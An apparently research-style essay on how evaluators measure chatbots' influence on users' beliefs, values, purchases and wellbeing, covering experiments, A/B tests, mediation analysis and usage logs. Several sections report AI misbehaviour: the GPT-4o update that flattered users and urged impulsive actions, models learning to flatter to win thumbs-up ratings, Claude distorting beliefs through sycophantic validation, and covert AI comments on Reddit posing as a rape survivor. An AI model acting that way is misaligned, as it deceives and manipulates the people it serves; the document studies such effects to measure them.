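Tadepalli goes further, arguing that AI persuasion has had no visible effect in the real world. One piece of evidence is that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and many other things can move an election by four points. The low reply rate is more informative about chatbots, since generated advertisements aren't conversations.

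Survey experiments and field experiments measure different things. A survey experiment estimates the effect of a conversation once it takes place, which is what an evaluator needs to compare two models or prompts. To estimate how many people a deployed model would influence, the evaluator also needs to know how often such conversations happen.

### When nobody tells the model to persuade

Most people who use a deployed model talk to one that hasn't been instructed to change their minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied this case with 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals and six language models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a topic such as tax reform, voting or chatbot design, and the rest talked to the same models about travel. The researchers asked the models only to act as discussion partners.

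About 44% of those who discussed a policy said that the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on political questions and 1.30 on questions about chatbots, on scales from 0 to 10. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include random variation in people's answers. If that variation had a standard deviation of 1 point for each answer, two answers would differ by about 1.1 points on average even if no one's views changed. Identifying a real effect therefore requires comparison with the travel group. That comparison showed a significant shift, though a smaller one than in studies where researchers told models to persuade.

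Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether the shifts went in the same direction as those in deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models, but not after the conversations about travel.

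This could mean that both processes work by informing people. Hewitt and colleagues do not claim this, since similar shifts can have different causes, and another of their results suggests that the processes differ. The deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations with models left it unchanged. The researchers suggest that the models may have agreed with users too readily, which would involve the emotional pathway, but they did not test this.

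Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, looked for a less obvious kind of influence. They had 200 Americans each read three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city that a partner doesn't want to move to. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and completed a questionnaire about their own values. For the second dilemma, 150 first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

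After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal goals, especially achievement and status, relative to social ones such as security and concern for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) compared with the group that read the text. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

The researchers also tested whether repeating the models' wording in their own writing had shifted people's values. People sometimes come to believe what they have just written, and participants wrote their advice before answering the questionnaire. The researchers compared each person's advice with the messages their model had sent them and with the messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's distinct content words that also appeared in the model's messages was 5 to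 7 percentage points higher for the person's own conversation than for the other person's. People had evidently picked up wording from their chats, but how much they picked up did not explain how far their values shifted.

This is evidence against the wording explanation, but it doesn't rule it out. Nobody randomized how much people repeated the model's words, and 150 people are too few to detect a weak relationship. An evaluator could get better evidence by randomly assigning half of the participants to complete the questionnaire before writing their advice. If repeating the model's words causes the shift, the shift should be smaller in that group.

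The experiment doesn't separate the other pathways either. The fixed text only restated considerations from the dilemma, while a live model could raise new ones. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the text, which gave people more time to think.

In both studies, users' opinions of a model poorly predicted how much it influenced them. Participants in the policy study rated GPT-5 lower than most of the other models, but it changed their views about as much. In the values study, favorable ratings didn't significantly predict whose values shifted. Participants in both studies had to discuss a set topic, so neither study shows how often such shifts happen in ordinary use. The short-lived change in values could still matter, because people often consult a chatbot just before making a decision.

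### A sales agent on 100 websites

Shoppers usually arrive already thinking about the topic, so exposure should be less of an obstacle to selling than to political persuasion. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) is the largest field test of selling and covers 60 online shops, 25 travel sites and 15 service businesses. Between May and September 2026, software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, a sales agent called Javo, or an otherwise identical agent that ran on GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with human staff instead.

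Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and the paper reports no independent statistical review, study registration or external ethics approval. These are reasons for caution about its results. The plan allows a shortfall of up to 10% in the comparison with human staff, but the results use a limit of 7%. The conclusion is the same under either limit, because the lower end of the interval is −5%.

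Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% relative to no agent (95% interval 5.1 to 14.9). This is an intention-to-treat effect, although only 8.07% of visitors in that group ever wrote to the agent. The paper also divides the two figures:

10.0% ÷ 0.0807 ≈ 124%

Tannenbaum warns that 124% isn't an identified effect on the visitors who wrote, partly because they probably intended to spend more than average anyway. If they would have spent three times the average without an agent, they would have accounted for 24% of revenue, and the effect on them would be 10.0 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 41%. The agent's greeting may also have influenced visitors who never replied, in which case the 41% estimate would also be wrong.

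The comparison between the two AI agents avoids part of the problem. Visitors saw the same button and greeting, and wrote their first message before either model had produced anything. Almost the same share of visitors wrote to each agent (8.07% and 8.06%). Among visitors who wrote, Javo's rate of purchases, bookings and inquiries was 21.6% higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's.

However, the paper also reports that Javo earned 16.9% more revenue per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent, counting everyone. The 92% who never wrote had the same experience with both, so the difference must come from the other 8%. Unless Javo's customers also placed larger orders, that 8% would need to generate about

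16.9 ÷ 21.6 = 78%

of all revenue. The paper's own planning assumptions imply that they would make about 29% of purchases. The two revenue results together also imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less than no agent (1.100 ÷ 1.169 ≈ 0.94). None of this is impossible, but the results need an independent check before anyone relies on their size.

The trial measured total sales but did not test how Javo increased them. In the transcripts, Javo was more likely than the other agent to ask about needs before recommending something (82% of conversations vs. 61%), resolve objections (60% vs. 39%) and propose a next step (88% vs. 68%). But the trial did not randomize these behaviors, and according to the paper, this analysis cannot prove what caused the sales. An audit found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the other agent's, so invented facts probably don't explain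 Javo's advantage. Better use of true facts, more skillful selling and greater rapport all remain possible explanations.

### Covert tests and consent

A field experiment is most realistic when people don't know what it is testing, which makes informed consent difficult. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules required disclosure of AI comments, but the researchers did not tell the users and told the moderators only afterwards. Some comments were written as if by people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess personal details about the recipient, such as age, gender and politics, from earlier posts.

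The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, many users objected, and the researchers decided not to publish the results. People on the forum had agreed to hear counterarguments from other people, but they had not agreed to take part in research or to have a model profile them, and they had no chance to refuse.

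The deception also limited what the experiment could show. A comment from an invented survivor gives readers false information about who is speaking and a reason to trust and sympathize with the writer, so a change of mind could have come through information, persuasion or emotional engagement. The forum's users had also asked to be challenged, so even this experiment did not measure persuasion among people who hadn't sought it.

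Researchers can tell people they are in a study without revealing its hypothesis. Rahman and colleagues told participants that the research concerned advice and the assessment of language models, explained afterwards that it had measured changes in values, and let them withdraw their data. In the sales trial, both AI agents identified themselves as AI, but visitors could learn how the sites used their data only from a privacy notice and a consent banner. For a long study of a covert chatbot, an evaluator could recruit volunteers, warn them that versions of the assistant may differ in ways they won't learn about until the end, and let them leave at any time. The warning might make some volunteers more suspicious, so the effect could be somewhat smaller than among unwarned users.

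## What can a company's A/B tests show about pathways?

A company that runs a chatbot can run a field experiment every time it updates the model, with far more users than most researchers could recruit. By randomly assigning users to the old or new model, the company can get a sound estimate of the update's total effect on whatever it measures. Learning about pathways is harder, because an update usually changes many things at once and the company mostly measures how much people use the product.

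*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta randomly assigns users to a new model or the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and compares the two groups over seven days. Seven of the eight models it deployed after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement.

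### Breadth and depth of engagement

Meta's two main outcomes are breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the test week, such as days, in which the average user engages at all, and it counts everyone in the arm. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Three of the versions had these effects:

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
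| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Depth can mislead because the new model may change who counts as engaged. Suppose that with the current model, 40 out of 100 users send 10 messages each. The new model has no effect on those 40 but attracts 10 more people, who send 2 messages each. Depth falls from 10 to

(40 × 10 + 10 × 2) ÷ 50 = 8.4

although nobody sends fewer messages. The average over all 100 users rises from 4 to 4.2, which is the correct result.

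Depth can also rise without anyone talking to the model more. If a model drove off those 10 light users, depth would rise from 8.4 to 10, or 19%. Version 11 raised depth by about as much, but it also raised breadth, so a loss of light users probably doesn't explain the increase. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting the average for everyone assigned to each arm.

Even a sound estimate of engagement doesn't identify the pathway. Versions 11 and 12 used many more emojis than earlier ones. Across all 15 versions, including those Meta tested before launch, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that wrongly refused an ordinary user's request fell from over 20% to under 5%. People may have talked more to a new version because it was warmer or because it answered more of their questions.

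Some of Meta's tests were narrower. Letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7% compared with a text-only model. The images caused that gain, but people may have come back because the images were useful or because they were fun. Another test compared two training algorithms that started from the same model and data. One produced 1.5% more breadth, but the test doesn't show why, because the algorithms may have changed the tone, length and content of the replies all at once.

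### Splitting an effect at Etsy

The main attempt to add mediation analysis to A/B tests comes from the online marketplace Etsy. *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests* (Yin and Hong, 2019) analyzes a test of a new version of Etsy's product recommendations. Clicks on recommendations rose by 28.3%, but the share of users who bought something rose by only 0.22%, which was not statistically significant. Clicks on ordinary search results fell by 1.4%. Yin and Hong suspected that the new recommendations sold more products but also drew shoppers away from search, where some would have bought something.

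The mediator of interest is therefore the number of search clicks. But Etsy has hundreds of pages and features, and the new recommendations could change what people do on any of them. Some of these unmeasured mediators are upstream, meaning they affect search clicks. For example, shoppers who find better recommendations may stay longer and then search more. Others are downstream of search clicks, such as the number of product pages people open from the search results.

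Yin and Hong define a generalized indirect effect that includes every route through search clicks, even if the route also passes through upstream or downstream mediators. Their generalized direct effect is only loosely "direct", because it includes all other routes, even those through unmeasured mediators.

To estimate the two effects, they fit two regressions. T is 1 for the new recommendations and 0 for the old ones, M is the number of search clicks and Y is whether the person bought something:

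M = a₀ + a₁T + e₁

Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂M + b₃TM + e₂

The b₃ term allows search clicks to matter more or less with the new recommendations. The effects are

indirect effect, with the new recommendations = a₁(b₂ + b₃)

direct effect, with search clicks at their old level = b₁ + b₃a₀

and they add up to the total effect. At Etsy, the direct effect on purchases was +0.496% and the indirect effect was −0.276%, for a total of +0.220%. The direct effect was statistically significant, so Etsy launched the new recommendations and planned to improve search.

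The method assumes that all relationships are linear, including those between unmeasured variables, and that the mediators don't interact. It also assumes an extended form of sequential ignorability, in which each mediator is as good as random once we know the treatment and the mediators before it.

Yin and Hong present a proof that, under these assumptions, the two regressions give the right answer even if nobody measures the other mediators. This holds for downstream mediators but not, in general, for upstream ones. Suppose a new chatbot affects learning, trust and the user's rating of a savings product as follows:

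learning = T + u

trust = learning + v

rating = 2 × learning

Here u and v are independent differences between users, each with variance 1. The example meets all the assumptions, and trust has no effect on the rating, so the indirect effect through trust is 0 and the direct effect is 2. Among users of the same chatbot, trust has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 2 with the rating. If the company measures only trust and the rating, the coefficient on trust is therefore 1. The new chatbot raises trust by 1, so the regressions give an indirect effect of 1, half of the total effect.

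The proof wrongly treats the unexplained variation in upstream mediators as unrelated to the mediator of interest. In the example, people who learn an unusually large amount also have unusually high trust in the chatbot. Yin and Hong themselves note that e₁ and e₂ are correlated when such mediators exist. This correlation is the ρ of sensitivity analysis, and the regressions are reliable only if it is zero.

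Shoppers' intentions may also confound the Etsy result. People who arrive intending to buy probably click on more search results and buy more, whichever recommendations they see. Etsy lets people buy without an account, so Yin and Hong had little background data to adjust for such differences. By their figures, a 1% drop in search clicks reduces purchases by about 0.2% (0.276 ÷ 1.366 ≈ 0.2). If half of that association came from shoppers' intentions, the indirect effect would be about −0.14% and the direct effect about 0.36%, which would no longer be statistically significant.

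### Would the method work for a chatbot?

Suppose a chatbot's new version is warmer, more accurate and wordier, and the company wants to know how much of the rise in sales came through trust. If the company measured only trust, it would attribute some of the effect of learning to trust, as in the example above.

The other assumptions are also doubtful. Linearity conflicts with earlier experiments, in which each extra claim added less persuasion than the one before, and people liked a moderately warm model better than a very warm one. The mediators probably interact, because people may find a fact more convincing when they trust its source. Yin and Hong also assume there are no loops, in which two mediators affect each other, but trust and learning can do this throughout a conversation.

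Etsy can count every search click, but a chatbot company has no record of how much each user trusts the model. It would have to guess from the transcripts or survey users, and those who reply may be unusually trusting. The company would learn more by testing tone, accuracy and length in separate arms, which would at least show the total effect of each.

### Past tests as instruments

Large companies can also use their old experiments. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. In *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017) propose using an archive of such experiments to study mediators that no single test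 can isolate. Their example is a video service that can't promote funny videos without also changing how many serious ones people watch.

The method treats each test group as an instrument, a source of random variation that affects the outcome only through the mediators. It then applies the earlier regression across arms to groups from many different tests. Suppose two chatbot updates had these effects:

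| Update | Trust | Quiz score | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 points | +0.1 points | +1.00 pp |
| B | +0.1 points | +0.4 points | +1.75 pp |

If trust and learning are the only pathways, the results in both rows fit only if each point of trust adds 1.5 pp and each quiz point adds 4 pp. Neither update isolated a pathway, but comparing them separates the two effects because the updates changed trust and learning in different proportions. If every update had raised both in the same proportion, no number of tests could separate the effects.

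Small effects create a further difficulty. Suppose that trust has no effect on spending, but agreeable people both trust the chatbot more and spend more. By chance, some test groups will contain slightly more agreeable people, and those groups will have higher average trust and higher average spending. Peysakhovich and Eckles show that this bias remains even with infinitely many tests. In the simplest case, where users' trust differs only because of their agreeableness, the bias is

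γ × noise ÷ (noise + signal)

Here γ is the effect of agreeableness on spending, with agreeableness scaled so that one unit raises trust by one point. The noise is the variance in a group's average trust due to chance, and the signal is the variance in the tests' true effects on trust. If trust has a variance of 1 among users and each group has 10,000 people, the noise is 1 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0001. If tests typically change trust by 0.01 points, the signal is 0.01² = 0.0001. The company would then estimate an effect of γ/2, although the true effect is zero. With a million people in each group, the bias would fall to about 1% of γ.

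The same false correlation appears when the two versions in every test are identical, as Meta has warned and *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) repeats. The problem also appears in real archives, even at a large scale. In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) compared effects on a short-term and a long-term metric in 96 comparisons at Netflix. The slope between the two sets of effects was about 50% steeper when they cut each experiment to one million users than when they used 15 million.

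Companies can correct for much of this. Bibaut and colleagues estimated the shared noise from differences between individual users and subtracted it, which typically removed about 63% of the bias. Peysakhovich and Eckles kept only the groups with large effects, where chance matters less. In simulations based on 798 Facebook test groups, this came close to the accuracy of knowing each test's true effect on the mediators. A company can also split every group at random and measure the mediator in one half and the outcome in the other, so that having more agreeable people in the first half can't raise spending in the second.

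None of these corrections accounts for updates that affect the outcome by routes other than the mediator. Bibaut and colleagues explain that, in a linear model, the slope can still measure the mediated effect if those other effects are unrelated to the effects on the mediator. With the example's slope of 1.5 pp per point of trust, an update that raised trust by 0.4 points would raise purchases by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 pp through trust.

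This condition is more plausible for an archive of unrelated website changes than for successive versions of a chatbot. A company usually trains each version towards the same goals, so desirable features tend to improve together. Over the same period, Meta's models became more positive and more cooperative, and refused fewer reasonable requests. If the warmer versions were also more helpful, analysts using the archive would attribute some of the effect of helpfulness to trust. Updates that made the model warmer but less helpful would be especially useful, but a company has little reason to test many of them.

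### Predicting long-term effects from short tests

Archives can also help a company predict outcomes that take too long to observe. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The company first uses old data to learn how the short-term outcomes predict the long-term one. It then predicts the long-term outcome for each person in a new experiment and compares the averages of the two arms. Athey and colleagues report that in a California job training program, employment over the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

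The index extends the idea of a surrogate outcome to several short-term outcomes, which must together meet Prentice's criterion. An index built from trust and learning would therefore assume that no other pathway affects the long-term outcome, so it can't be used to find out whether one does. The short-term outcomes must also have the same relationship to the long-term outcome in the old data and the new experiment, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) calls comparability.

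Suppose that in a chatbot company's old data, each extra daily message in the first week is associated with a 2 percentage point higher chance of still using the product after six months. A new version adds 1.5 messages a day, so the index predicts a gain of 3 percentage points. Confounding could again make this prediction too high, because people with more free time may both write more and stay longer. And if the new version gets people to write more through flattery that they later tire of, six-month retention may not rise.

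A predictor of engagement can also fail because the company has trained its model to score well on it. Meta used a reward model to predict which replies people would find more engaging. On conversations from ordinary users, it scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. But version 12 was the one that failed to increase engagement.

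For many product changes, short tests still work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a case where the effects estimated from an index after the first month were indistinguishable from the effects on revenue over 18 months. The experts in the workshop agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week results would have led to the same decision as the two-month results 95% of the time.

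Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions, and they may be the closest parallel to flattery. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that turned off some of the signals that demote clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, users without these signals were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Seven-day tests of chatbots would miss a reversal like this. The workshop did not study chatbots, but the paper suggests chatbots may face a similar problem.

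Effects can also be slow without changing sign. On social media, according to the workshop, a change in how the platform ranks content takes about a month to reach half of its long-term effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, then by the end of a seven-day test it has reached only

1 − 0.5^(7/30) ≈ 15%

of that size. Chatbots may be faster or slower, and a company can find out only by running some long experiments.

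### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

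OpenAI had run an A/B test before releasing the update. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and most of the company's automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

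The A/B test probably measured users' approval correctly. But people may give a thumbs-up because a reply is accurate or because it takes their side, and the total doesn't distinguish between these reasons. OpenAI had also begun using the same kind of feedback as a reward in training. If the model learned in training to win approval by agreeing with users, this would have appeared as an improvement in the A/B test.

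Nie and colleagues at Meta found a similar bias in their own data. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained on these ratings could learn to flatter. The researchers therefore did not use predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, but they did use them to help select training examples.

OpenAI could not say exactly what had caused the sycophancy. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. It could have tested this by releasing the changes to different groups of users, separately and in combination. To learn about pathways, it would also have needed to measure how often each version agreed with users who were wrong, and what those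 users did next.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A longer test of user approval might have revealed the problem if users had grown tired of the flattery, but not if they had kept enjoying it.

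### What the tests leave out

Most of the consequences of a conversation happen outside the app. A company can see that a user spent an hour talking to its chatbot about a quarrel, but not whether they apologized afterwards. It can record a purchase on its own site, but usually not a savings account opened at a bank. Linking the test data to surveys or outside records would help, if users agreed.

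A/B tests also assume that one user's chatbot doesn't affect another user. Yin and Hong acknowledge that they rely on this assumption and can't guarantee it. Suppose a new version raises a user's chance of buying a product by 4 percentage points, and recommendations from friends add another 2 points if all the friends use it. In a test where 10% of everyone's friends have the new version, those recommendations add 0.2 points in both arms, so the difference between the arms is 4 points. A full release would raise the chance of buying by 6 points.

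Short tests also over-represent heavy users. A seven-day test would reach everyone who uses the chatbot daily, but only about 23% of people who use it on one random day a month (7 ÷ 30). If occasional users are easier or harder to influence, the result will not apply to the whole user base.

Outsiders can check very little of this. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives no figures from the A/B test. Nie and colleagues report percentage changes in depth, but they describe it only as an aggregate measure of engagement and don't say whether it counts messages, minutes or something else. Readers therefore can't work out whether users given the new model spent more time with it, on average, than users in the other arm spent with theirs, counting those who never engaged.

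## What can usage logs show when nothing was randomised?

Most chatbot conversations happen outside any experiment, but the company usually logs them. For each message, a usage log typically records the text, time, account identifier, model version and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It doesn't record what the user believed beforehand, what they heard from friends or saw in advertisements, or what they did after closing the app. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, note that OpenAI's platform also lacks basic information such as users' gender and earlier experience with AI.

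### Who asks, and who keeps talking

Suppose a company links its log to its sales records. Of the customers who asked the chatbot about a savings product, 12% bought it, compared with 8% of those who didn't ask. In a randomized test, these figures would mean an effect of 4 percentage points. In a log, they are compatible with no effect at all. Suppose that 24% of customers who already intend to save buy the product, and 4% of the others do, with or without the chatbot. If 40% of the people who ask already intend to save, but only 20% of those who don't ask, the purchase rates are

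asked: 0.40 × 24% + 0.60 × 4% = 12%

did not ask: 0.20 × 24% + 0.80 × 4% = 8%

Adjusting for users' intentions would remove the difference, but the log doesn't record intentions. A user's first message is a partial substitute because it was written before the model replied. Later messages are poor substitutes because the model may already have influenced them.

Evaluators often keep only long conversations because they contain more to analyze. As with Meta's measure of depth, this can create a spurious difference between chatbots even if users were assigned to them at random. Suppose that 20% of users are keen, buy at a rate of 30% and talk for a long time to any chatbot. A warm chatbot also keeps another 20% of users talking, who buy at a rate of 2%. Warmth doesn't change whether anyone buys, but the purchase rate among long conversations is 30% with the plain chatbot and 16% with the warm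 one. Conversation length depends partly on how the model behaves, so the evaluator has to start from everyone who opened a chat.

### Use that is both cause and effect

Lonely people may turn to a companion chatbot, and heavy use may make them lonelier. Phang and colleagues saw signs of both in the four-week ChatGPT trial that accompanied their log study. Participants who socialized less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and heavier users socialized less by the end (−0.22).

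Ordinary regression can't handle this loop, as a two-week example shows. Half of the users happen to use a companion heavily in week 1, which raises the share of them who are lonely at the end of that week from 40% to 60%. In week 2, 75% of the lonely users and 25% of the others use it heavily. Someone who was lonely after week 1 scores 20 points higher on a loneliness scale at the end of week 2 than someone who wasn't, and use in week 2 has no effect on the score. Compared with light use in both weeks, heavy use in both therefore raises the loneliness score by 0.20 × 20 = 4 points.

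| Comparison of heavy use in both weeks with light use in both | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 12.7 points |
| Adjusting for loneliness after week 1 | 0 points |
| Weighting | 4 points |

Without adjustment, the estimate is too high because the people who kept up their heavy use were mostly lonely. Adjusting for loneliness measured after week 1 removes this bias, but it also removes the real effect of the first week's use, which worked by making people lonely.

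Marginal structural models, which the epidemiologist James Robins developed for treatments that doctors adjust as a patient's condition changes, avoid both errors by weighting people instead. Each person counts as 1 ÷ (the probability of the use they chose, given their history). Of 1,000 people who used the companion heavily in week 1, 600 are lonely, and 450 of those use it heavily again. Of the 400 who aren't lonely, 100 do. The weights turn these back into 450 ÷ 0.75 = 600 and 100 ÷ 0.25 = 400, the mix that would exist if loneliness had no influence on use. The evaluator then fits a model for the average loneliness that each pattern of use would produce:

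average of Y(a₁, a₂) = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are 1 for heavy use in weeks 1 and 2. In the example, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 0.

The method assumes that in each week, use is as good as random among people with the same recorded history. Whatever their history, people must also have some chance of using the companion heavily and some chance of using it lightly, and the evaluator must estimate those chances correctly. Logs rarely support the first assumption, because they record mood only when someone talks about it. Regular surveys would help, though a bereavement between two surveys would still go unrecorded. Even a perfect analysis would estimate only the total effect, without separating the pathways.

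### What the log studies found

Phang and colleagues, at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran 25 automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Each classifier prompts a language model with one question, such as whether the assistant used a pet name. Five broad classifiers detect signs such as loneliness or dependence in a whole conversation, and narrower ones run only if a related broad one gives a positive result.

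In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers for emotional content fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text chats. The accompanying trial, which assigned people to voice or text, found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. An evaluator with only the logs might have concluded that voice makes people more emotional, and it is rare to have an experiment that can check a pattern in the same product's logs.

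The study also followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. Most classifiers rarely or never flagged conversations from most of these users. Among the top tenth, ranked by their share of emotional conversations, that share rose steeply, to more than half for a few people. Over time, emotional conversation stayed level or declined for most users and increased for a small group. Part of the decline may be an artifact, because people entered the study on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice, and unusually heavy use tends to fall back afterwards. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model or events in users' lives caused the increases.

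In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for each harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

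Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. This describes what the model did, which is only the first step towards changing what a user believes. Most of the users were asking for validation and building on it, and the log can't show what they would have believed without it. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never mention it to the chatbot.

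Signs of actual harm were also more common when users seemed attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This is consistent with emotional engagement leading to harm, but the same classifier labelled attachment and harm from the same transcript, and someone in a crisis may show more of both.

To study trends, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the new models, because it continued over several months and the people giving ratings may have changed. The share of risky conversations can also rise when their number stays the same. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 300 are complaints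 about simple mistakes, a better model that stops making those mistakes raises the risky share from 5% to 50 ÷ 700 = 7.1%.

Surveys can record motives that logs lack. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults why they used AI and, a year later, whether they had trouble controlling their use. People with stronger motives of any kind reported more problems. A mediation analysis attributed 60% of this association to using AI for emotional purposes and 18% to how often people used it.

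The year-long gap doesn't establish the direction of causation, because nobody measured problematic use at the start. The mediators and the outcome also came from the same survey and overlap in content. For example, emotional purpose included using AI "to manage my feelings", and the scale for problematic use covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of that scale. Suh and colleagues say their mediation models describe the association and can't establish a causal sequence.

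### When a classifier measures the mediator

An evaluator who can't ask users whether they trust a chatbot may have a classifier judge it from the transcript. In the earlier savings example, 60% of users trusted the warm chatbot and 30% trusted the plain one, and the indirect effect through trust was 3 percentage points. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of trusting users and 80% of the others. It will label 56% of the warm chatbot's users and 38% of the plain one's as trusting, a difference of only 18 points. The labels also mix the two kinds of user, so the gap in purchases between them shrinks from 10 to 5.8 points with the warm chatbot. The estimated indirect effect is

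0.18 × 5.8 ≈ 1 pp

If the classifier is right four times out of five, the analysis therefore misses two-thirds of the indirect effect. The missing 2 points appear as a direct effect, as also happens with noisy survey answers.

Classification errors that depend on the chatbot or the outcome can instead create a false pathway. If the classifier mistakes the model's friendliness for the user's trust, a warm chatbot will seem to raise trust even if it doesn't. If the classifier treats "I'll open the account" as a sign of trust, trust will seem to cause purchases. An evaluator can reduce both problems by showing the classifier only what the user wrote before deciding, and by checking its labels against human labels separately for each version of the model.

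Conversation length causes errors too. Phang and colleagues warn that a rule which flags a conversation if any message triggers a classifier produces more false positives in long conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. A behavior linked to emotional overreliance appeared in 9.8% of users' messages, but 63.2% of conversations contained at least one such message. If each message independently had a 9.8% chance, a conversation with ten user messages would have a 1 − 0.902¹⁰ = 64% chance of being flagged. A model that only made conversations longer would therefore appear to increase overreliance.

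Measuring rare behaviors requires an extremely accurate classifier. If a classifier rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations "severe", those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues report. Over 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the classifier could still often confuse "moderate" with "severe". Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

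### Bans, outages and forced model changes

Sometimes an outside event changes who can use a model, for reasons unrelated to users' moods or plans. Researchers call this a natural experiment and often analyze it with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group.

Suppose a company withdraws its warm chatbot. Monthly purchases among its users fall from 12% to 9%, while purchases among users of another model fall from 10% to 9%:

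(9% − 12%) − (9% − 10%) = −2 pp

The method allows the two groups to differ from the start. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the withdrawal, purchases would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If the warm chatbot's users were already losing interest and their purchases would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the true effect is −1 point. Similar trends before the withdrawal make the assumption more believable but can't prove it.

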